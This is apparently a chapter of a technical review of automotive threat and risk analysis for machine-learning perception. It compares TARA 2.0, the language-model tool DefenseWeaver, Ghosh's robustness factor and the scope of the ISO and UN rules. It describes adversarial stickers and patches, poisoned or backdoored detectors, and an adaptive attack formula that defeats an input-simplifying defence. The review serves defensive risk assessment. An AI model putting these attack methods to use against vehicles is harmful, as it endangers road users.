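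| Sensitivity | Link to a person | Protection | Impact × weight | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Easy | None | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | Severe |
| High | Easy | Strong | 100 × 8 = 800 | Major |
| High | Difficult | None | 10 × 9 = 90 | Moderate |
| Medium | Difficult | None | 1 × 5 = 5 | Negligible |

Benyahya and colleagues argue that the usual weights undervalue privacy. In their example, an attacker links a vehicle's location to a user's identity, which has a major privacy impact but causes no other harm. The usual formula gives a total of 10, which counts as negligible, while TARA 2.0 rates the impact as moderate. But the standard does not use those weights. An analyst who rated each category separately would keep the major rating, so TARA 2.0 lowers the privacy impact in this example compared with the standard.

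### Automation and expert judgement in TARA 2.0

TARA 2.0 rates feasibility by attack potential, with a simpler scale and an additional factor for the SAE level.

| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, $t$ | Up to 1 month | Up to 6 months | Up to 3 years | Over 3 years |
| Expertise, $e$ | Layman | Proficient | Expert | Multiple experts |
| Knowledge, $k$ | Public | Restricted | Confidential | Strictly confidential |
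| Window of opportunity, $o$ | Unlimited | Easy | Moderate | Difficult |
| Equipment, $q$ | Standard | Specialised | Bespoke | Multiple bespoke |
| SAE level, $l$ | Level 5 | Level 4, remote operator | Level 4, operator on board | Level 3 |

The sum is

$$F=t+e+k+o+q+l$$

and a low sum again means an easy attack. In Benyahya's thesis, a sum of 0 or 1 means critical feasibility, 2 or 3 high, 4 to 7 medium, 8 to 10 low, and 12 or more very low. A sum of 11 has no rating, apparently by mistake.

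The table shows the effect of the new factor on two of Ghosh's attacks, the sticker on the lens and the remote lens flare, with Ghosh's scores converted to this scale.

| Attack | Level 5 | Level 4, remote operator | Level 4, operator on board | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on the lens | 2, high | 3, high | 4, medium | 5, medium |
| Remote lens flare | 7, medium | 8, low | 9, low | 10, low |

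Both attacks are rated more feasible when fewer people can intervene, but having an operator on board does not make it harder to put a sticker on a lens. The operator may prevent the crash afterwards, which is a reason to lower the impact rating, as TARA+ does. Level 3 gets the most points even though its user does not have to watch the road and may only take over on request, and a car that misreads a sign makes no request.

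TARA 2.0's simpler scale also changes the result more than the SAE factor does. The lens flare attack rates very low on the standard's scale, largely because it takes six months to prepare. TARA 2.0 gives six months 1 point out of 3, so the same attack on a driverless car rises to medium.

The other new input concerns the experts themselves. Benyahya and colleagues found that six of the seven steps in a standard TARA depend on expert opinion. They propose an objectivity index

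$$O=\frac{c+r+m+p}{4}$$

where $c$ is how certain the experts are, $r$ whether several groups reviewed the analysis, $m$ whether they used measurable criteria or automated tools, and $p$ how impartial they are. Each is a number from 0 to 1. Instead of calculating a single risk value, analysts plot $I$, $F$ and $O$ for each attack path in three dimensions. They give priority to paths with a high impact, a low feasibility sum and a high objectivity index.

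The index makes the basis of a rating more visible, but the experts assign the numbers themselves, so an overconfident team can give itself a good score. The priority rule is also risky for attacks on perception. Experts will often be less certain about a new kind of attack. The low index would then move that attack down the list, even though it may need more investigation.

### The demonstration on a Level 4 vehicle

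Benyahya and colleagues demonstrated TARA 2.0 on a planned vehicle for ULTIMO, a European project preparing Level 4 vehicles to carry passengers and goods. The item they analysed was the central processing unit, which combines the sensor data, determines how the vehicle moves, controls the doors and hands over to manual or remote driving. They identified 14 assets and 27 damage scenarios, including failing to detect objects, failing to recognise traffic signs, and detecting obstacles that do not exist.

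A Microsoft tool generated 550 threats from a data-flow diagram. The team removed duplicates and threats that existing controls could handle, which left 40 threat scenarios. They worked through two in detail: spoofing satellite positioning data, with six attack paths, and linking a vehicle's location to a user's identity, with seven.

On one spoofing path, an attacker with physical access to the CAN bus feeds in false positions. The team rated the path's feasibility as medium at Level 4 and found that it could become high at Level 5. On the thesis's scale, this means a sum of 4 or 5 at Level 4, close enough to the boundary with high for the loss of the operator to change the rating. With a sum of 6 or 7, the rating would have stayed at medium.

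The identity path had the moderate impact described above. Both paths received 1 for peer review, because several experts took part, and 0.5 for impartiality, because the experts worked for vehicle manufacturers, so neither could score above 0.875 for objectivity. The spoofing path scored higher than the identity path because spoofing is better documented and an automated tool had found it. In the final plot, the most critical paths were the one through the CAN bus, because of its feasibility, and the jamming of the satellite signal from outside, because of its impact. The team recommended encryption and redundancy for the positioning data, and anonymisation for data that contain users' identities.

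The demonstration shows that analysts can carry out the method from start to finish, but it is weaker evidence that the results are better. The team compared its analysis of a generalised design with an earlier standard TARA of a real Level 4 vehicle, so some differences may come from the vehicles rather than the method. Neither detailed example involves an attack on a perception model, and Benyahya and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's automotive template does not fully cover autonomous driving, so an analyst who wants to include AI attacks has to find them elsewhere.

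### Threat catalogues as a source of AI attacks

An early source, the 2021 report by Dede and colleagues, described attack scenarios for automated driving, including altered road signs and a poisoned stop-sign detector. More recent catalogues are broader. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS (unrelated to the lidar benchmark of the same name), a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems. It includes poisoned training data, compromised suppliers, inputs that evade a model and theft of a model through its outputs. NIST's classification adds what the attacker knows about the model, which the analyst needs for the knowledge factor.

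An analyst can use a catalogue entry without changing the TARA procedure. After reading an entry on poisoned training data, for instance, the analyst would add the images and labels to the assets, look for attack paths such as the one through the labelling company, and then rate impact and feasibility as usual.

The list in UN Regulation No. 155 has more force than any of these catalogues, because manufacturers have to cover every threat on it. The entry closest to an attack on perception is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Adding adversarial patches and poisoned training data to the list would oblige every manufacturer to analyse them, and the procedure could stay as it is. The threat report from the research project PRISSMA already combines the two fields, covering both the regulation's list and defences such as adversarial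 training.

A catalogue of attacks describes them in general terms but does not rate how feasible each one is for a particular car. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, say that fixed threat libraries also lack detail about individual components and are hard to keep up to date. They propose generating the attack paths with a language model instead.

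### Attack trees from a language model

DefenseWeaver starts with a description of the vehicle's hardware, software versions, interfaces and connections. The user supplies the threat scenario, the attacker's possible entry points and the component under attack. A conventional search algorithm finds every route from the entry points to that component and discards irrelevant components. The system then splits the routes into pieces containing one component and its connections, so that the language model does not have to process the whole vehicle at once.

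Three agents based on GPT-4 do the remaining steps. The first works out how an attacker could get through each piece and draws a small attack tree. The second joins these trees and sends back any that do not fit. The third scores the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment needed for each step, then rates the impact. Yang and colleagues used expert examples from 116 threat scenarios to fine-tune the first agent. The third looks up similar past cases before it scores a new one.

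To rate a whole path, DefenseWeaver takes the highest score for each factor among the steps the attacker must complete. If the attacker can choose between alternatives, it uses the one with the lowest total. Taking the highest score works well for expertise, since one expert can carry out several steps, but less well for time. Suppose an attack has two steps that take a month each. Each step scores 4 for time on the standard's scale, and so does the whole path, although two months of work should score 17. If the other factors add up to 8, the path's feasibility is high with a time score of 4 and very low with 17.

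Yang and colleagues compared the system's attack trees with those of seven security professionals for four car components, a drone and a ship's navigation system. Each professional drew one for each of the six, then scored the system's trees and the other professionals' trees from 1 to 4. The average scores were as follows.

| Measure | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
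| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| New attack methods | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Level of detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Match with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Time per tree | 0.43 minutes | 36.12 minutes |

The experts who competed against DefenseWeaver also judged the trees, though not their own, and five of them had helped to set the criteria. Some criteria suit a language model. For example, a tree earned full marks for detail by naming specific known vulnerabilities, and for novelty by including more than three unexpected methods. The feasibility and impact ratings counted only as part of the score for sound logic, where DefenseWeaver's lead was small. The comparison is therefore good evidence that DefenseWeaver finds more attack paths much faster, but it provides little evidence of whether it rates them correctly.

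Tests on real cars provide stronger evidence. Guided by the trees, the researchers reported 11 practical attack paths in four cars, and the manufacturers and suppliers fixed the weaknesses. Two of the paths fell short of their goal because the researchers could connect to a chip but couldn't get past its protection to read the software. In two of the cars, the attack would follow the same route from the infotainment system through the gateway to the unit that controls the doors, but the first car's gateway had an outdated software library and the second's had an exposed debugging port. DefenseWeaver rated the risk 3 for the first car and 4 for the second, a difference that a general catalogue would probably have missed.

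Xiaomi and the supplier United Automotive Electronic Systems already use the system, which has generated more than 8,200 attack trees. Language models much stronger than GPT-4 are now available, so a newer version could well do better. But none of the six test cases was a perception model, and the user still has to think of the threat scenario. If nobody lists the road scene as an entry point, nothing in the input would lead the system to suggest an attack such as a sticker on a sign.

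### Suppliers and updates

A TARA also needs information that the carmaker may not have. The supplier of a perception model knows how it trained the model, while the carmaker knows which other sensors could catch a mistake. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, drew on their industry projects and discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. They found that companies share as little as possible because a TARA reveals weaknesses. They also knew of no common format for exchanging results. They recommend that contracts between carmakers and suppliers specify what they will share and which rating method they will use.

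Even with the same method, a supplier cannot judge the impact on a vehicle it does not know. Song, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers*, have the carmaker adjust the supplier's ratings. For safety, the formula is

$$I_{\text{veh}}=\log_b(I_{\text{sys}}+\varepsilon)\,(C_{\text{type}}+C_{\text{backup}})$$

where $I_{\text{sys}}$ is the supplier's rating, $C_{\text{type}}$ reflects the type of vehicle and $C_{\text{backup}}$ the number of systems that could take over the function. Both coefficients range from 1 to 3. The base $b$ sets how strongly the supplier's rating counts, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm defined. The carmaker converts the result back into one of the four impact levels.

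Song and colleagues tried this on a virtual Level 3 electric car. The unit that controls the rear wheels could cause unintended acceleration, which is severe when considered alone, but they lowered the rating to major because the car's central computer could detect and limit the acceleration. They raised the rating for a failed software update from negligible to major.

For attacks on perception, a carmaker should lower the impact rating because of a backup only if the backup would still work during the attack. A second camera counts as a backup if the first one breaks, but the same altered sign may fool both.

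Ratings also go out of date. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to keep the risk assessment current, but Grimm and colleagues found that the standard mentions updating threat scenarios only in a side note. They propose rules for when to reopen a TARA. If a newly discovered weakness lies on a known attack path, the analyst rates the path's feasibility again. If no known path includes it, the analysis has missed a threat. After an incident, the analyst corrects the impact of a known damage scenario or adds a new one. A new software or hardware version also calls for an update.

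These rules could work for attacks on machine-learning perception. If researchers publish an adversarial patch that fools the supplier's detector, the carmaker would re-rate the existing attack path for patches. If researchers discover that umbrellas trigger a backdoor, the carmaker might have to add an attack path that starts at the labelling company. In both cases, the carmaker has to know which machine-learning model each car uses, and the supplier has to report when it retrains one.

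### The objection that no input measures the model's fragility

A TARA with all these improvements could still give a fragile model and a robust one the same rating. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, the signs designed to turn a 40 km/h limit into 60 usually fooled YOLO v5 but never CenterNet. An analyst who took "altered speed-limit sign" from a catalogue could easily rate both detectors the same. The SAE factor in TARA 2.0 would not distinguish them either, because it depends only on the level of automation.

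Defenders of the standard procedure can answer part of this objection. The researchers had made those signs for YOLO v5. To attack CenterNet, someone would have to find out that the car uses it and develop a new pattern. The existing factors for knowledge and time cover that effort. If a carmaker's testers need months to fool a model, the analyst can enter those months as elapsed time. An attack on a robust model then gets a lower feasibility rating without any new factor.

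This does not work when the success rate changes but the effort stays the same. Suppose a supplier retrains a detector, and a patch that used to work in 60% of frames now works in 95%. The attacker needs the same time, knowledge and equipment as before, so the feasibility score does not change, and the standard has no rule for turning a success rate into points. The carmaker could repeat the same attack tests on every new version and reopen the TARA whenever the results get worse, but the analyst would still have to decide how much to change the rating. Ghosh's additional factor for robustness is meant to address this problem.

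## The case for rating the robustness of the algorithm

Ghosh proposes scoring the perception model's robustness and adding that score to the points for the attacker's effort. A robust model keeps giving correct outputs when someone tampers with its input, so an attack on it would count as less feasible. The standard allows this because it lets companies choose how to rate feasibility. Ghosh published the method in 2023 with Zaboli, Hong and Kwon, and described it in full in the 2024 dissertation. The method also changes how analysts look for threats and calculate impact and risk.

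### Starting from losses instead of assets

Ghosh uses STPA-Sec to find threats. STPA-Sec is the security version of a safety method called systems-theoretic process analysis. According to *UniSTPA* (2025), Young and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec to bring information security into safety analysis. The analyst starts with unacceptable losses and works back to the interactions that could cause them.

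For the object classifier, these losses include death or injury, damage to property and stolen intellectual property. Ghosh names three hazards that could lead to them: the car does not stop or steer around an object in its path, it reacts to an object that is unimportant or does not exist, or details of its design leak. Ghosh then maps the system's functions and their connections, and considers what would happen if an element sent wrong information, sent information at the wrong time or to the wrong recipient, or sent none. The last step is to list possible causes, and the table shows some of Ghosh's 27.

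| Element | What goes wrong | Some of the causes |
|---|---|---|
| Object near the car | It has a misleading appearance | Tape, paint or a mask; light projected onto the object or the lens; an adversarial image |
| Classifier | It gives a wrong label | Manipulated code or data |
| Classifier | It gives the label too late | A busy interface or slow execution |
| Classifier | It gives the label to a service that should not have it | A spoofed interface |

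The first row, which covers altered, hidden or projected objects outside the vehicle, is the main improvement over Ghosh's standard TARA. That analysis mentioned tape on a traffic sign to explain the feasibility scores, but none of its threat scenarios covered such objects. The STPA-Sec analysis gives them their own entry, so an analyst has to consider them. The last row covers another threat missing from the standard analysis, disclosure of the classifier's outputs, which an attacker could use to copy the model.

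STPA-Sec deserves only part of the credit, because Ghosh added a category for physical objects around the car, and an analyst could add the same category to a standard TARA. Ghosh also carried out both analyses, so they do not show what two independent teams would find. The list of 27 causes does not include training data, so an analyst who relied on it could still miss a poisoned model.

### Combining the two methods

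STPA-Sec has no built-in way to rate risk. Ghosh therefore assigns each cause to a STRIDE type, which turns it into a threat that the rest of a TARA can handle. Tape on a stop sign, for example, would become tampering. The analyst then looks for attack paths and scores each one:

$$V=t+e+k+o+q+r$$

The first five terms are the usual ones: elapsed time $t$, expertise $e$, knowledge $k$, window of opportunity $o$ and equipment $q$. Knowledge now includes what the attacker knows about the car's surroundings. The new term $r$, the robustness factor, is higher for a more robust model. The total $V$ runs from 0 to 18, where 0 to 6 means high feasibility, 7 to 12 moderate and 13 to 18 low. As in the standard's example, the easiest path sets the feasibility $F$ of the whole threat.

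The impact depends on the type of object involved:

$$I=S\cdot O+T+L$$

Here $S$ is the severity of injuries, $O$ is how often crashes involve that type of object, $T$ is the average recovery time and $L$ is the financial loss. Ghosh gives $I$ a range from 0 to 3.

The risk is

$$R=\frac{1+I\times F}{1+M},\qquad M=C+D$$

where $C$ is how well someone or something can control the attack and $D$ is how easily the car can detect it. Both run from 0 to 2, so the mitigation factor $M$ can reach 4.

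### An illustration with two detectors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless car could use either of two detectors, and an attacker wants to hide a pedestrian with a printed patch. The effort adds up to 5 for both detectors ($t=1$, $e=2$, $k=1$, $o=0$ and $q=1$). The fragile detector has a robustness factor of 1 and the robust one has 3. The impact is 3, nobody can take control ($C=0$), and the car has some chance of detecting the attack ($D=1$). High feasibility counts as 2 and moderate as 1.5, as in the formula from Ghosh's standard TARA.

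| | Either detector, without $r$ | Fragile detector | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total $V$ | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Feasibility $F$ | High (2) | High (2) | Moderate (1.5) |
| Risk $R$ | $(1+3\times2)/2=3.5$ | 3.5 | $(1+3\times1.5)/2=2.75$ |

The TARA gives the carmaker a reason to prefer the robust detector only if it includes the robustness factor, because the risk value then reflects the difference in robustness.

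The effort total of 5 is close to the boundary between high and moderate. If the robustness factor runs from 0 to 3, it can change the rating only for effort totals of 4 to 6 and 10 to 12. A patch with an effort total of 3 or less stays at high feasibility even if the model is so robust that the patch never works. A carmaker could fix this by leaving an attack path out of the rating if the attack fails in thorough tests, until someone finds a version that works.

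### Ghosh's own examples

Ghosh scored three cases using published results and some assumptions. In the first, an attacker uses printed posters against a speed-limit detector that has a good defence. In the second, an attacker uses a patch on the back of a truck against a detector whose defences perform poorly. The third case involves a traffic-cone detector that performs poorly in abnormal conditions and, by assumption, has no defence against attacks.

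| Case | Effort | $r$ | Total | Rating by the bands | Rating as listed | Rating without $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit signs | 14 | 3 | 17 | Low | Low | Low |
| Patch on a truck | 7 | 2 | 9 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Traffic cones | 7 | 1 | 8 | Moderate | High | Moderate |

The second and third cases need the same effort, so comparing them should show what the robustness factor adds. Ghosh rates the undefended detector as easier to attack, but its total of 8 falls in the moderate band. Once that rating is corrected, the factor does not change the rating in any of the three cases.

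The points may also come from a different scale than the bands. The first case has 4 points each for time and equipment, which in the standard mean up to a month and specialised equipment. On the standard's scale, the five original factors can add up to 57, far above Ghosh's maximum of 18 for six factors. Using the standard's bands would not support adding the robustness factor either, because the first case would be medium and the other two high with or without it.

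These examples therefore show how to enter a robustness score, but they are not evidence that the score improves the ratings. Ghosh also calls for tests with many more models, attacks and defences.

### Where the robustness score comes from

Ghosh scores a model on its performance in normal, abnormal and adversarial conditions. Each of the three scores above matches the number of these conditions in which the model does well. The truck case gets 2 out of 3 because Ghosh assumes good performance in the first two. Under attack, its defences reach only 0.5 to 0.6 on AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model with almost no protection against the attack can therefore get two-thirds of the available points.

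Abnormal conditions affect security somewhat, since an attacker can wait for fog or low sun. Good performance on a clear day with no attacker is weak evidence that the model is hard to fool. An analyst could therefore base $r$ only on tests under attack, including attacks in bad weather.

The cases also use different measures. The speed-limit result is an accuracy of 80% to 90%, the truck result is an AUROC and the traffic-cone result is a score of 65.8%. Ghosh acknowledges that no standard measure of robustness exists.

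One concrete test comes from NIST. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ask whether a car would recognise a stop sign early enough to stop. The stopping distance in metres is

$$d=\frac{v\,\tau}{3.6}+\frac{v^2}{250\,\mu}$$

where $v$ is the speed in km/h, $\tau$ the reaction time in seconds and $\mu$ the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph (48 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. The researchers ran five detectors on the same images and averaged their probabilities for the stop sign. The average has to reach a set threshold while the car is still farther away than the stopping distance. They also measured how much the detectors disagreed, as a rough sign of uncertainty.

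Most of the tests used a simulator, with some real recordings as a check. Fog and low sun reduced performance the most, and it dropped further when bad weather coincided with an obstructed sign. The tests included vandalised signs, but vandalism is a weaker challenge than a pattern optimised against a particular detector. The average performance of five detectors is also a better measure of how difficult a scene is than of how robust the one model in a car is.

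A carmaker could apply the same distance test to its own detector, using a set of adversarial patches. If a patch delays recognition until the sign is 40 metres away, the car in the example can still stop on a dry road but not on a wet one. A robustness score based on this test would reflect that difference, which average accuracy can hide.

### Attackers who know the defence

A test with known attacks does not show how a model will respond to an attack designed to get around its defence. In Ghosh's speed-limit case, the defence replaces each image with a simplified approximation, which can remove small adversarial changes. The tests used four general-purpose attack methods that are older than the defence. An adaptive attacker would include the defence in the optimisation:

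$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_p+J\big(f_\theta(g(x+\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)$$

Here $g$ is the step that simplifies the image, and the other symbols mean the same as in the original formula for adversarial examples. The attacker now looks for a change $\delta$ that still works after the simplification. An accuracy of 80% to 90% against the older attacks does not guarantee any minimum accuracy against this one.

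The analyst can respond by giving the adaptive attack its own path. In the illustration, suppose that bypassing the robust detector's defence takes more time, expertise and knowledge, raising the effort from 5 to 8, and that the defence then provides no protection, so $r=0$. The total is 8, the same as for the known patch, so the feasibility stays moderate. But if the attacker publishes the finished pattern, others only have to print it, so the effort might fall to 2, which would make the feasibility high.

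A robustness score needs a date and a list of the attacks used to measure it. The carmaker should also have testers who know how the defence works try to defeat it, and should repeat the rating when a new attack appears.

### Counting the same weakness twice

Ghosh writes that a less robust model also lowers the expertise, time and equipment an attacker needs. If so, the same weakness can lower the total through several ratings. For example, if retraining makes a detector harder to fool, the analyst might add 1 point each for time and expertise and also raise $r$ from 1 to 3, so that a single improvement adds 4 points.

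Testers can avoid the overlap by holding the effort constant. They could give every detector the same attack budget, for example one expert for one week with public knowledge, and base $r$ on how often the resulting attack works. The first five factors would then describe the budget, and $r$ would describe the result. This approach also covers a retrained detector that an existing patch fools more often than before, because the effort stays the same and only $r$ falls. Ghosh's truck and traffic-cone cases come close to this approach, since they differ only in $r$.

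A similar overlap affects the mitigation factor. An analyst might count a defence that detects adversarial patches in both $r$ and $D$. The analyst should decide in advance where each defence belongs. A defence that keeps the model's output correct could count towards $r$, and an alarm that lets the car slow down could count towards $D$.

### Impact by type of object

Ghosh's reason for including the type of object is sound, since failing to detect a pedestrian is usually worse than failing to detect a traffic cone. But the formula does not produce usable ratings. For its inputs, Ghosh uses data on crashes in Michigan in December 2022 and assumed costs for each kind of injury. The last two columns of the table follow from those figures.

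| Object | $S$ | $O$ | $T$ (months) | $L$ (total, $ million) | $I$ | Loss per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.298 | 0.0253 | 4.65 | 259.9 | 264.6 | $1,313,000 |
| Cyclist or motorcyclist | 0.788 | 0.0066 | 2.15 | 25.3 | 27.5 | $487,000 |
| Vehicle | 0.191 | 0.2147 | 0.48 | 204.8 | 205.3 | $122,000 |
| Animal | 0.021 | 0.7534 | 0.044 | 22.9 | 23.0 | $4,000 |

All four impacts are far above the stated maximum of 3. The formula adds months to millions of dollars, and the financial loss makes up more than 90% of every result. (The recovery time for pedestrians should be 3.8 months by Ghosh's own figures, but this hardly affects the total.)

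The loss is also a total for all crashes of that type. Vehicles get a much higher impact than cyclists and motorcyclists because the data include 1,683 vehicle crashes and only 52 with cyclists or motorcyclists, but the loss per crash is four times as high for cyclists and motorcyclists. An analyst who used the totals would therefore give priority to the wrong attack.

Another problem is multiplying severity by frequency, which makes sense for accidents but not for attacks, because an attacker can wait for a pedestrian. The average severity for pedestrians is about 62 times that for animals, but the multiplication reduces this ratio to about two.

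The severity column alone would work better. Its values already lie between 0 and 3 and put the four types of object in a plausible order. But each value is an average over minor and fatal crashes, whereas the standard would rate a potentially fatal collision as severe. The analyst also has to identify the object the car might hit. If the attack hides a stop sign, for example, the danger is to whoever is crossing the road.

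### Risk values outside the standard's scale

With $I$ up to 3, $F$ up to 2 and $M$ up to 4, the risk formula can give values from $1/5=0.2$ to 7, but the standard requires a whole number from 1 to 5. Capping the results at 5 would erase differences between the most serious risks, and rounding 0.2 gives 0, which is not on the scale.

A small change would solve this. If the impact runs from 0 to 2, as in Ghosh's standard TARA, and the mitigation factor divides only the second term, the formula becomes

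$$R=1+\frac{I\times F}{1+M}$$

The result always lies between 1 and 5, and the analyst only has to round it.

Adding controllability and detectability is harder to defend. Suppose a car detects an attack perfectly but has no time to brake, so $D=2$ and $C=0$. Then $M=2$, and Ghosh's formula cuts the risk to a third even though the collision still happens. Detection should lower the risk only if the car can act on the warning.

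### What later work has done with the idea

Benyahya and colleagues acknowledge that Ghosh's method addresses threats specific to perception, but object that it complicates the risk calculation. Their own TARA 2.0 has no robustness factor. The objection is fair for the impact and mitigation formulas, but a single robustness score adds no more work to the calculation than TARA 2.0's SAE factor does. Most of the work is in running the tests needed to assign that score.

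Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, cite Ghosh's work and treat lack of robustness as one of five weaknesses of neural networks that can lead to attacks. They rate an attack's feasibility as high, medium or low, without using a robustness score. A sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road gets a medium rating because the attacker has to be nearby, and poisoned training images get a high one because they are easy to insert.

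The recommended defense against the sticker is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. This training doesn't change how close the attacker has to get to the vehicle. If access alone determines feasibility, the rating stays at medium even if the training works, and the carmaker cannot show in its TARA that the measure has reduced the risk.

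## The case for one joint analysis of safety and security

Pavlitska and colleagues propose examining each weakness of a neural network in a HARA and a TARA side by side, rather than having safety and security engineers work separately. The proposal is most useful for attacks that neither group is clearly responsible for.

The stickered stop sign is one of them, because it combines a deliberate attack with a performance shortfall of the kind that SOTIF covers.

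### Which standard covers an altered sign

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) includes a table that assigns causes of hazardous events to standards. Three rows could apply to the sticker.

| Cause in the table | Standard | Why it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 | The classifier misreads a sign that people can still read |
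| Impact from the vehicle's surroundings, including passive infrastructure | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and others | A road sign is passive infrastructure |
| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 | Someone altered the sign on purpose |

The introduction to ISO 21448 also lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as a possible cause of danger, especially in systems that use machine learning. This describes the classifier's weakness well. However, ISO's stated scope for the standard excludes "cybersecurity threats". It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, but that exclusion seems meant for people who misuse a feature of the car, and a person who alters a sign isn't using the car.

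Whether ISO 21448 covers the sticker therefore depends on whether the sticker counts as a cybersecurity threat. If someone had painted the same pattern as graffiti, without meaning to affect cars, the standard would cover it, even though the classifier would make the same mistake and the same crash could follow. The camera image is identical in both cases, so the car cannot distinguish them.

ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't settle the question either. Its scope includes the interfaces of a vehicle's electronic systems. On a narrow reading, it covers only attacks that interfere with one of those systems. On a broader reading, the camera is an interface, so the standard also covers an attacker who sends false information through it without touching the car.

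The definitions in UN Regulation No. 155 can be read to include or exclude adversarial attacks on perception. The regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset that a threat can exploit, which fits a classifier that misreads signs with stickers. But it defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign is not obviously a cyber threat to a component.

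Annex 5, the regulation's threat list, has no entry for altered signs or road scenes. The mitigations it lists for the closest entries mostly would not help.

| Threat in Annex 5 | Listed mitigation | Effect on a stickered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed messages, such as false satellite positioning | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | None, because a sign sends no message to verify |
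| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | None, because the attacker does not use remote access |
| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | None, because the attacker does not need access to the car |
| Falsified driving data, such as speed or direction | Access control, and comparison of data from different sources | A comparison with a map could reveal the missing stop sign |

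The regulation requires a manufacturer to consider "any other relevant risk" besides the listed threats, so it cannot ignore the sticker just because it is not on the list. If the listed measures are irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another suitable one. But the approval authority would first have to decide that an altered sign is a relevant risk, a discretion it does not have over listed threats.

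Poisoned models fit the annex better. The annex lists software manipulated before it goes through an otherwise intact update process, and hardware or software engineered to enable an attack. A perception model with a backdoor could match either description.

The UN can change the list fairly quickly. In April 2023, UNECE published a proposal to improve the examples of spoofing threats. The countries present approved it that June by 35 votes to none, and it took effect in January 2024. Adding an entry for manipulated surroundings would not require a new regulation.

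The newest of the four documents, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI systems that affect a vehicle's safety. It gives guidance on the life cycle of a dataset, the choice of safety requirements, the testing of the AI component, and the renewed approval of a retrained model. Developers have to combine the evidence into an argument that the AI system is safe enough. But ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the existing vehicle standards. It can help a carmaker build a more robust classifier once someone has identified the sticker as a risk, but it doesn't assign responsibility for identifying that risk.

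### Revisions and laws in 2026

The current revisions may not settle the boundary between safety and security. *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, December 2025) described a second edition that would improve existing concepts, introduce new ones and add guidance. Breier and Hou still based their 2026 analysis on the 2021 edition. ISO has also marked ISO 21448 for revision, but the scope of an approved ISO project, apparently the new edition of that standard, still excludes cybersecurity threats.

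ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a companion document to ISO/SAE 21434, could matter more for perception. It introduces the targeted attack feasibility, the rating an attack should have after the carmaker has applied its security measures. With such a target, a carmaker would have to show that an attack on its classifier had become harder. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) gave early 2026 as the expected publication date, but a draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), appeared only in July.

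According to the NIS Cooperation Group, the EU's AI Act applies to vehicles indirectly, by amending the EU's vehicle safety rules. Where an AI system is a safety component, type approval must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements include Article 15, which names data poisoning and adversarial examples and treats both as cybersecurity problems, wherever the attacker introduces the false input. As of January 2026, full implementation for vehicles was scheduled for 2 August 2027.

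The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, exempts vehicles because Regulation No. 155 already covers them. It does apply to components that a supplier sells separately, other than spare parts. These components can include software, so a supplier of perception software could have duties under the act.

A new UN subgroup is working out how to approve components separately from whole vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. How far this would apply to Regulation No. 155 was still undecided in May 2026. That month, two Chinese organisations also gave the UN working party proposals and a report on the status of China's vehicle data security standard.

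### The EU risk assessment

EU member states treat attacks on perception as a cybersecurity risk. The NIS Cooperation Group completed their assessment in January 2026, and it came out the following month with the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026). National experts identified the risks and rated the impact and likelihood of each, and the group then discussed the results in a workshop. The 14 top risks were rated critical in impact and medium in likelihood, the highest combination that any risk received.

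One of these is an attacker who changes how an automated driving system works "through adversarial techniques". As evidence, the group cites Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, false road signs on a digital billboard that made a car stop in the middle of the road, and a lidar attack from 110 metres away on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h.

The group rated most risks to the sensors lower. It reasoned that false sensor data does harm because the processing system misinterprets it, so it discussed the danger under that system. This approach places the weakness in the perception model, as a SOTIF analysis would, but still classes the cause as an attack.

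The group concludes that the existing approval rules address adversarial techniques if manufacturers implement them properly, but its reasons don't fully support this. It describes Regulation No. 155 as requiring a TARA that includes "manipulation of sensors and perception data", but Annex 5 has no entry with that wording. It also relies on the fallbacks that ISO 26262 requires when a sensor is compromised, such as a shutdown or a handover to the driver. A stickered sign doesn't trigger these fallbacks, because the camera is not compromised and delivers a correct image of the altered sign.

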